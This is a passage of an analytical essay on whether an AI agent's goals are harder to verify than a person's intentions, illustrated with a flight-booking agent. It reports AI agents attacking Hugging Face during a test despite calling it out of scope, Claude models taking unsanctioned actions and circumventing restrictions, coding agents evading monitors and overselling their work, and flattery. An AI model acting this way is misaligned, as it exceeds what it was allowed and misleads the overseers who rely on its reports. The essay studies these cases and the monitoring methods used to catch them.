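This method makes an AI's goals easier to check than a person's in one respect, because researchers can give a model a preference and then see whether it reports that preference correctly. They can't give a traveller random tastes in flights to test her in the same way. But the models had no reason to hide their preferences, so this experiment cannot show whether an AI with a hidden aim would report it.

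### Looking inside

Neuroscientists have tried to identify people's intentions without relying on what they say or do. In 2007, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues asked people in a brain scanner to decide privately whether to add or subtract two numbers they would soon be shown. The researchers could identify the choice from activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Prefrontal Contribution to Decision-Making under Free-Choice Conditions* lists this study among several imaging studies that link the region to decisions people make without an external cue.

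Other studies have looked for the intention before the person is aware of it. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, a 2013 review, describes an experiment by Soon and colleagues in which people chose between two movements. Scans predicted the choice with 55% to 60% accuracy up to seven seconds before people reported making it. A replication with a more powerful scanner, *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, also detected intentions about seven seconds before people reported them, although the brain area that predicted the choice was on the opposite side from the one in the original study. More recently, *Motor Intentions Decoded from fMRI Signals* reported that scans could show which type of movement people were about to imagine.

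A scan that is right 70% of the time would be of little use to somebody checking a flight booking. Suppose the traveller has said she prefers noon to 6 a.m., and the verifier is 95% sure that this is true. If the scan then indicates 6 a.m., the odds in favour of noon fall from 19:1 to about 8:1 (19 × 0.3/0.7), so the verifier should still be 89% sure that she prefers noon.

A decoder also has to learn from examples in which the researchers already know what the person intended, usually from what the person did next, and it may not work outside the context of those examples. In *The effect of context and reason on the neural correlates of intentions*, a decoder trained on people's intentions in one context could still identify an intention when people had a different reason for the action, but it failed when the context changed. A decoder trained on the traveller's choices in a laboratory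 might therefore fail when she is at home looking at fares.

Researchers have much better access to AI models than to brains. The finest scans in these brain studies measured blood flow in cubes a millimetre wide, each containing tens of thousands of neurons, and blood flow lags a few seconds behind their activity. Researchers can record and change every number an AI model calculates. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. Before starting the second line, the model had represented possible words to end it with, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit" and inserted one for "green", the model wrote a different line that ended in "green".

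This resembles decoding an intention from a brain scan, but the evidence is stronger because the researchers changed the plan and the model's behaviour changed with it. Samuel Marks and colleagues tested a harder case in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the team that could only converse with the model failed. Some of the successful teams' evidence came from the training data, so the result does not show that examining the internals alone would have been enough.

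A planned rhyme and a planted objective are both more definite than the aim of doing what a traveller wants. To work out which aim a part of the booking agent represents, the verifier needs examples in which the aim is already known, just as reading intentions from a brain scan requires examples in which the intention is known. But the verifier can create almost unlimited examples for an AI, so in this respect an AI's goals are easier to verify than a person's intentions.

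### Running the same test again

A verifier can also copy an AI and run it repeatedly from the same starting point. Suppose an agent recommends a certain flight 50% of the time when the flight pays no commission and 60% of the time when it does. With ten trials of each kind, chance would typically shift the difference between the two rates by about 22 percentage points, which would hide the 10-point effect. With 1,000 trials of each kind, chance would shift it by about 2 points, and the effect would be obvious.

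The verifier can't usefully ask the traveller about the same three flights 1,000 times, because she would remember her earlier answers, get bored and start to wonder what the questions were for. She would also form preferences as she answered. Asking 1,000 different travellers would show what people want on average, but not what she wants.

Repeated trials can at best show the verifier what the agent would do in every situation, which Armstrong and Mindermann assume is already known. Even with that knowledge, the verifier would need some other basis for separating the agent's goal from its competence. Evidence from inside the model could provide that basis, because it bears on how the agent chooses as well as what it chooses. The trials are also informative only if the agent behaves the same way when it recognises a test.

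### Reasons to mislead

The parity argument leaves out the incentives that the traveller and the AI have to reveal or hide what they want. The traveller usually wants the agent and the verifier to understand her, because if she hides her dislike of early mornings, she may end up on the 6 a.m. flight. An AI that is trying to serve her also has a reason to be open about its goal, but one that is trying to raise her spending has a reason to hide it. The verifier does not yet know which kind of AI this is, so what the AI says about its goal is much weaker evidence than what the traveller says about her intentions.

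Her incentives can change, though. Once she has spent a night in the airport and wants her money back, it is in her interest to say she would never have accepted a layover. She may even believe it. If her employer is paying, she might also hide that she chose a flight for its air miles. The verifier can rely on her most when she speaks before the booking and will have to live with the result.

AI systems sometimes reveal what a person with something to hide would keep quiet. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Großmann quotes one agent that recognised the attack as "outside intended scope" but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. This is unusually good evidence about motive, since investigators rarely get such a record of a human suspect's thinking.

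AI systems may become harder to monitor in future. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, defines *monitorability* in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute has tracked the properties that make models monitorable when testing them before release. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected.

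OpenAI researchers studied possible causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they control what their written reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text were also better at reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as their intelligence increases.

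These trends show only that verifiers are losing some of their evidence about models' aims, not that those aims are worse than before. The traveller's intentions, by contrast, are about as easy to infer as her grandmother's were. So even if human intentions and AI goals were equally hard to verify today, AI goals might become harder to verify.

### How courts infer intent

Courts regularly have to establish what someone intended, often when that person has a strong reason to lie. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), an English case about company directors who had misstated why they were raising money, Lord Justice Bowen said that a man's state of mind is hard to prove but is as much a fact as the state of his digestion.

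Without a confession, a court looks at what the accused did, said and knew. Preparation, concealment and a motive all suggest intent, as does the likely result of the act, though the law limits how much weight that result can carry. Under England's Criminal Justice Act 1967, jurors must consider all the evidence and don't have to conclude that someone intended a result just because it was the natural and probable consequence of what they did. US jurors may infer that someone intended the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. But in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court rejected an instruction telling jurors that the law presumes this, because the instruction could have relieved the prosecution of its burden of proof.

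The inference works because jurors know what ordinary adults understand. Someone who fires a gun at another person at close range almost certainly knows what will happen. Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to courts, which start by assuming that the accused is roughly rational and has recognisably human goals. The defence can present evidence to the contrary, such as a psychiatric report.

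A court would have less to rely on in deciding what an AI intended. When a coding agent deletes all the files on a user's drive, any programmer could have foreseen the result, but the agent may not have connected the command with its effect. A record of the agent's reasoning might show whether it did. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) warn that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and argue that developers should not make AI more capable in ways that make it harder to scrutinise.

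Verifiers could adjust the standard of proof to the stakes, as courts do. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while most civil claims need only be more likely than not. A verifier might accept modest evidence about an agent that books €95 flights, but require much more before the same agent manages the traveller's savings.

### Whether machines face a double standard

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that critics of opaque algorithms probably overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. A judge who refuses bail can give reasons, but they may leave out some of what influenced the decision. If such reasons are good enough from a judge, the paper argues, people should accept the same kind from an algorithm without also demanding an account of its inner workings.

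The paper bases this on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means explaining and predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, "She took the noon flight because she wanted to sleep" explains her choice by what she wanted, without mentioning neurons.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that an AI can be as transparent as a person, but denies that this is enough. He argues that the hidden processes behind human decisions are stable, similar from person to person and relatively safe, whereas AI systems change rapidly and developers train them on different data for different purposes. A person and an AI could therefore give equally plausible reasons even though the AI's hidden processes were much more dangerous. His examples include an AI that destroys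 humanity by following its instructions in a strange way and one that discriminates in new, less detectable ways.

Hill's claim that human processes are safe is doubtful, since people have started wars for motives they did not admit even to themselves. But his argument about uniformity does not depend on that claim, and human uniformity lets a verifier apply knowledge of other people to the traveller. However, AI systems may be less varied than he suggests. A million customers might use exact copies of one booking agent, which would be far more alike than any million people. Knowledge of one copy would apply to the rest, at least until the developer replaced the model or the copies picked up different information from their users.

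Zerilli and colleagues are right that a check of intent alignment should describe the agent from the intentional stance, as in "It was trying to find her the cheapest flight she would accept." No list of the model's internal numbers could replace that description. But the verifier also has to find out whether the description is true, and evidence from inside the model may help. Using such evidence about the agent isn't unfair just because nobody can get it about the traveller.

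### Where parity holds

The parity argument holds when conduct is the only evidence, because conduct alone cannot separate goals from competence in either a person or an AI. It also holds if the traveller has never formed a wish about layovers and the agent has no settled aim, because then there is no fact about either for better evidence to reveal.

Whether a person's intentions or an AI's goals are harder to verify depends on the question. The verifier can be surer that the traveller wants to be in Lisbon on Friday than that the agent is trying to get her there, because the traveller has little reason to lie and the verifier knows what people usually mean by such a request. For finer details, the agent may be easier to verify. With 1,000 trials, the verifier could measure quite precisely how much extra the agent will spend to avoid a 6 a.m. departure. The traveller may not be able to say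 whether her own limit is €30 or €60, and no brain scan would reveal it.

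## How detailed a model of the principal a check needs

The verifier needs to know enough about the traveller to choose between plausible comparators only if they would lead to different verdicts on what the agent did. A verifier who can't tell whether she would pay €30 or €60 to avoid an early start can still be sure that she did not want the agent to pay for her ticket with a stranger's card.

### Four things the agent might do

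The traveller has asked for the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday. The table compares four possible acts with her current wish, her informed wish and what she would endorse.

| Act | Current wish | Informed wish | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays with a stranger's card | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Books the €60 flight | Fails if she means to land on Friday | Fails if she would refuse the layover once she knew about it | Passes if she sees only the price, but may fail if she sees the itinerary |
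| Books the €95 flight | Passes, unless she already means to avoid early starts | Fails if she would need a €50 taxi | Passes, unless someone reminds her of the taxi |
| Books the €140 flight | Fails if she cares only about the fare | Passes if the early flight would mean a taxi | Depends on whether she also sees the €60 fare |

Even the verdict on the stranger's card relies on a model of the traveller, though a very crude one. If she were a fraudster, the agent might be doing exactly what she wanted, and it would be wrong for some reason other than misaligned intent. The verifier only has to assume that she isn't a fraudster, which is true of nearly all customers. The verdict also doesn't establish the agent's motive, since the agent may have found the card saved on a shared computer and assumed it was the traveller's.

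The three bookings require more knowledge, but not a full portrait of her. If the verifier learns that she has to be at a dinner in Lisbon on Friday evening, the €60 flight fails by her current and informed wishes, and she would reject it herself as soon as she saw the arrival date. A verifier could therefore proceed as follows:

1. List the versions of the principal's wishes that someone could reasonably defend for this task.
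2. Compare the act with each of them, assuming only what is true of almost everyone.
3. If the verdicts agree, stop.
4. If they disagree, look for a fact about the principal that would settle the matter, and find it out.
5. If they still disagree, choose a comparator and state the choice along with the verdict.

Step 1 is the weak point. A verifier who leaves out a reasonable comparator may find agreement where there is none, and one who includes far-fetched comparators will never find agreement.

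### Incidents in 2026

Several of the year's best-known incidents resemble the stranger's card. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the attack on Hugging Face for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They estimate that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part. They found that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help other agents cheat on the test and were inclined to help their peers.

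OpenAI wanted the agents to solve the tasks in its test. It would not have wanted the attack even if it had known more, because a score obtained by cheating is poor evidence of a model's skills. It is also hard to imagine anyone there approving the attack if an agent had proposed it. So the investigators could classify the attack as misaligned without knowing much about what OpenAI's staff had in mind. One of the agents had itself called the attack "outside intended scope."

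Other conduct in the same incident is harder to classify. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents an impossible task. It might have wanted them to report that the task was impossible and stop, or to keep trying in case they were wrong. Staff who had not noticed the mistake may have had no preference. Some agents also worked together on the intended solutions to their tasks. Most employers would welcome that, and it was unsanctioned here only because OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. A verifier would need to know this about the test's design to see anything wrong with the collaboration.

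Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model affected real people and organisations through "unsanctioned" actions, which Anthropic defines as actions beyond the intended scope of the evaluation. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so going online was not in itself a violation, and a verifier would need to know what the access was for. But the verifier would not have to decide whether the principal was the institute, which ran the test, or Anthropic, which made the model, because neither wanted the model to affect outsiders.

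In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of earlier cybersecurity incidents in which it called Claude's actions misaligned, although the models never strayed from their assigned exercises and sometimes tried to stop the task. The models would have passed a check that compared their conduct only with the assigned goal. The main doubt was about what the models believed, because a model that thinks it is attacking a simulation may be making an honest mistake. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still took offensive actions. Learning more about the principal's wishes would not have helped with this doubt.

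The milder cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) require more knowledge of the principal. Anthropic sorts them into four categories and says that those it has found so far had minimal real-world impact:

- **Running commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw.** Few users would want this done in their name, whatever they had asked for.
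- **Submitting a sensitive form on a real website.** This also fails by any plausible comparator, unless the user had asked for the form to be sent.
- **Working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee.** A user who needed the data might be pleased, at least until she learned how Claude had obtained it. The data's owner would object, but the owner is not the principal.
- **Using URL shorteners to get around limits in the tool with which Claude fetches web pages.** The user may have no view on this. Whoever set the limits might have meant to keep Claude away from certain sites, or might only have wanted to prevent technical errors.

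Anthropic calls all of these actions "unintended", which means it judges them against its own intentions. That is reasonable for its evaluations, where it sets the task. But when an employee uses Claude for her own work, she and the company may want different things, and whether the use of URL shorteners counts as unintended could depend on which of them is the principal.

### Flattery and unrequested help

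The comparators often disagree about flattery. Suppose the traveller has written a speech for the wedding dinner and asks the agent what it thinks. The speech is dull, but the agent calls it lovely. She may want reassurance, because it is too late to rewrite the speech. If she knew the guests would be bored, she might want the agent to tell her the speech is dull while she could still cut a page. She would endorse the compliment if she believed it, but perhaps not if she learned the agent praises every speech.

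In a 2025 report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, Anthropic counts sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) as a form of misalignment, though the report doesn't analyze it. This classification is easier to defend for a habit of praise than for a single compliment. Some people who show an assistant their speeches want criticism, so an agent that praises every speech can't be responding to what each person wants. A verifier can establish this habit by looking at many users. To judge the compliment to the traveller, the verifier would have to know why she asked.

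Unrequested work causes similar disagreements. After booking the flight, the agent might check her in, pay €12 for an aisle seat and add the flight to her calendar. Some travellers would be grateful, others would feel the agent had overstepped, and many would have no opinion until it happened. The verifier can be fairly lenient about the calendar entry, because she can delete it. The seat is more like the €45 for the noon flight, because the agent has spent her money on a guess.

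### What evaluators compare conduct with

Großmann notes that OpenAI and METR now use working definitions that count unauthorised, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour as misalignment, whether or not it causes harm. To apply these definitions, evaluators need a record or estimate of what the principal authorised or intended. They rarely have a detailed model of the individual user, so they use several substitutes.

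One option is to check against a written specification. For example, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had a language model judge each agent against a list of pass-or-fail criteria. They report high agreement between this judge and human annotators who used the same list. This agreement is evidence that the judge applied the criteria properly, but it is not evidence that the criteria were right.

The knowledge needed to write such criteria varies. In 56 of the 205 scenarios, the agent has to avoid irreversible acts that no reasonable person would intend, such as deleting active projects when a user asks it to delete old documents to free up space. Another 33 scenarios concern accessibility. For example, a user with poor eyesight who wants help with video calls may need larger text, so the agent has to discover a fact about this particular user from information in the scenario.

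*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, March 2026) describes a monitor that reviewed agents' sessions after they ended. It used a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to look for behaviour that seemed inconsistent with the user's intent or with internal security and compliance rules, and passed suspicious cases to human reviewers. The rules exist independently of the session, but the model has to guess the user's intent from what it can read there.

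By October, the company had added layers to its monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity), a model that reviews conduct, an agent that investigates further, an automated investigation and finally a human response. The stated purpose is to detect misalignment and "unauthorized agent behavior" early enough for people to intervene. A probe detects only patterns like those in its training examples, so it reflects the judgement of whoever labelled them. A model that reads the session can also take into account what the user asked for.

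Authorisation is a convenient standard because there is often a record of it from before the agent acted. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used it in a study of 8,600 coding sessions for Transluce, a research organisation. Zhang and her team wrote detailed rubrics for a judging model, with help from Claude Fable, and looked for two kinds of behaviour:

- *Monitor evasion*, in which the agent weakens monitoring or review of its work without the user's permission.
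- *Overselling*, in which the agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is.

To detect overselling, the judge mainly has to compare the agent's claims with its work. In one session, the agent announced that it had converted a set of tests after deleting one that it had failed to convert. To object to this, the judge needs to assume only that users want accurate reports. Whether an action counts as monitor evasion, however, depends on whether the user permitted it, and she may have done so outside the session.

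The judge also had to record whether each decision was a "tough call" and whether the case was severe. A severe case had to be blatant and persistent, show evidence of malicious intent, or have serious consequences, such as destruction that is hard to reverse. In sessions from a public dataset, 1.9% contained severe monitor evasion and 1.8% severe overselling. The rates in Transluce's own sessions were 0.0% and 0.1%. These figures mostly cover conduct that almost any user would reject, so they don't measure how often agents depart from what users want. They would probably never include an agent that always books a slightly worse flight than it could have.

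A summer 2026 post by Anthropic deliberately uses clear, concrete acts, such as altering records or hiding a code change, as anchor points for measuring similar failures. This helps evaluators agree, but it also directs their attention to conduct they can judge with the least knowledge of the principal.

Evaluators can learn more about individual users from their reactions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find misbehaviour from users' responses to it. This can reveal problems that nobody thought to put in a rubric. However, users can object only to what they notice and dislike, so the method is likely to miss successful flattery.

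OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) groups the company's current methods into fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which auditors try to provoke or uncover bad behaviour. Auditing can cover a wider range of behaviour than a fixed test, but auditors also need a standard for recognising a failure.

### Predicting one person's verdict

A judging model could be more useful if it could predict what this particular traveller would say. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave language models transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The models correctly predicted about 69% of each person's answers to a standard social survey. When the researchers repeated the survey two weeks later, people gave the same answers only about 81% of the time, so even a model that predicted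 someone's first answers perfectly would have got some of the later ones wrong.

*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (2025), by Tianyi Peng and colleagues, is less encouraging. They built "digital twins" of people from extensive data about each person and compared the twins' answers with the real people's in 19 studies. The twins reached 75% accuracy, but models given only each person's demographic details did just as well. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was about 0.2, though detailed personal information did improve it.

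A model can have both high accuracy and a low correlation because people often give similar answers. If 90% of travellers would reject a 22-hour layover, a model that predicts rejection for everybody is right 90% of the time, but it can't identify the student who would accept one. A verifier should therefore test whether a model predicts how a person differs from others. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither tested whether a model could predict someone's approval of an AI's conduct.

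### When to ask

If neither general knowledge nor a prediction settles the matter, someone can ask the principal. Let *p* be the chance that her answer would change the decision, *L* the loss that the change would avoid, and *c* the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile if:

*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the agent is about to book the noon flight for €140, and there is a 30% chance that the traveller would tell it to take the €60 flight instead, which would save her €80. The expected saving from asking is 0.3 × €80 = €24, so the agent should ask if the interruption costs her €5. At that cost, it should ask whenever the chance that she would switch is above 5/80, or about 6%. Even with a model that predicted her choice correctly three times out of four, the expected saving from asking would be 0.25 × €80 = €20, so the model would not be accurate enough to replace the question.

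The rule also explains why agreement among the comparators matters. Nothing the verifier could learn about the traveller's tastes would change the verdict on the stranger's card, so *p* is close to zero and there is little reason to ask. But a small *p* can still justify a question if the possible loss is large. A 0.1% chance of avoiding a €10,000 mistake is worth €10, which is why an agent should usually confirm before doing something expensive and irreversible.

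The verifier can use the same rule, with the loss measuring how bad it would be to pass a bad agent or fail a good one. If the verdict will apply to a million customers, that loss may be large enough to justify questioning many of them.

The calculation assumes that the agent can estimate all three numbers and express sleep, money and annoyance in euros. It also assumes that she will answer before the fare changes, and that her answer will be right. Suppose instead that when her answer changes the booking, the change is right only 60% of the time, and a wrong change costs her €80. The expected saving is then 0.3 × (0.6 × €80 − 0.4 × €80) = €4.80, and the question is no longer worth €5. The calculation also assumes that the agent asks few questions. She might not mind one interruption, but she would probably cancel the service if the agent asked her 20 questions about every trip.

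If the principal has never formed a preference about layovers, she may not give a stable answer when asked. She may find it easier to say whether she wants to make this decision herself, and how much the agent may spend without asking her. If she can't answer those questions either, the agent could hold a refundable ticket while she thinks about it.
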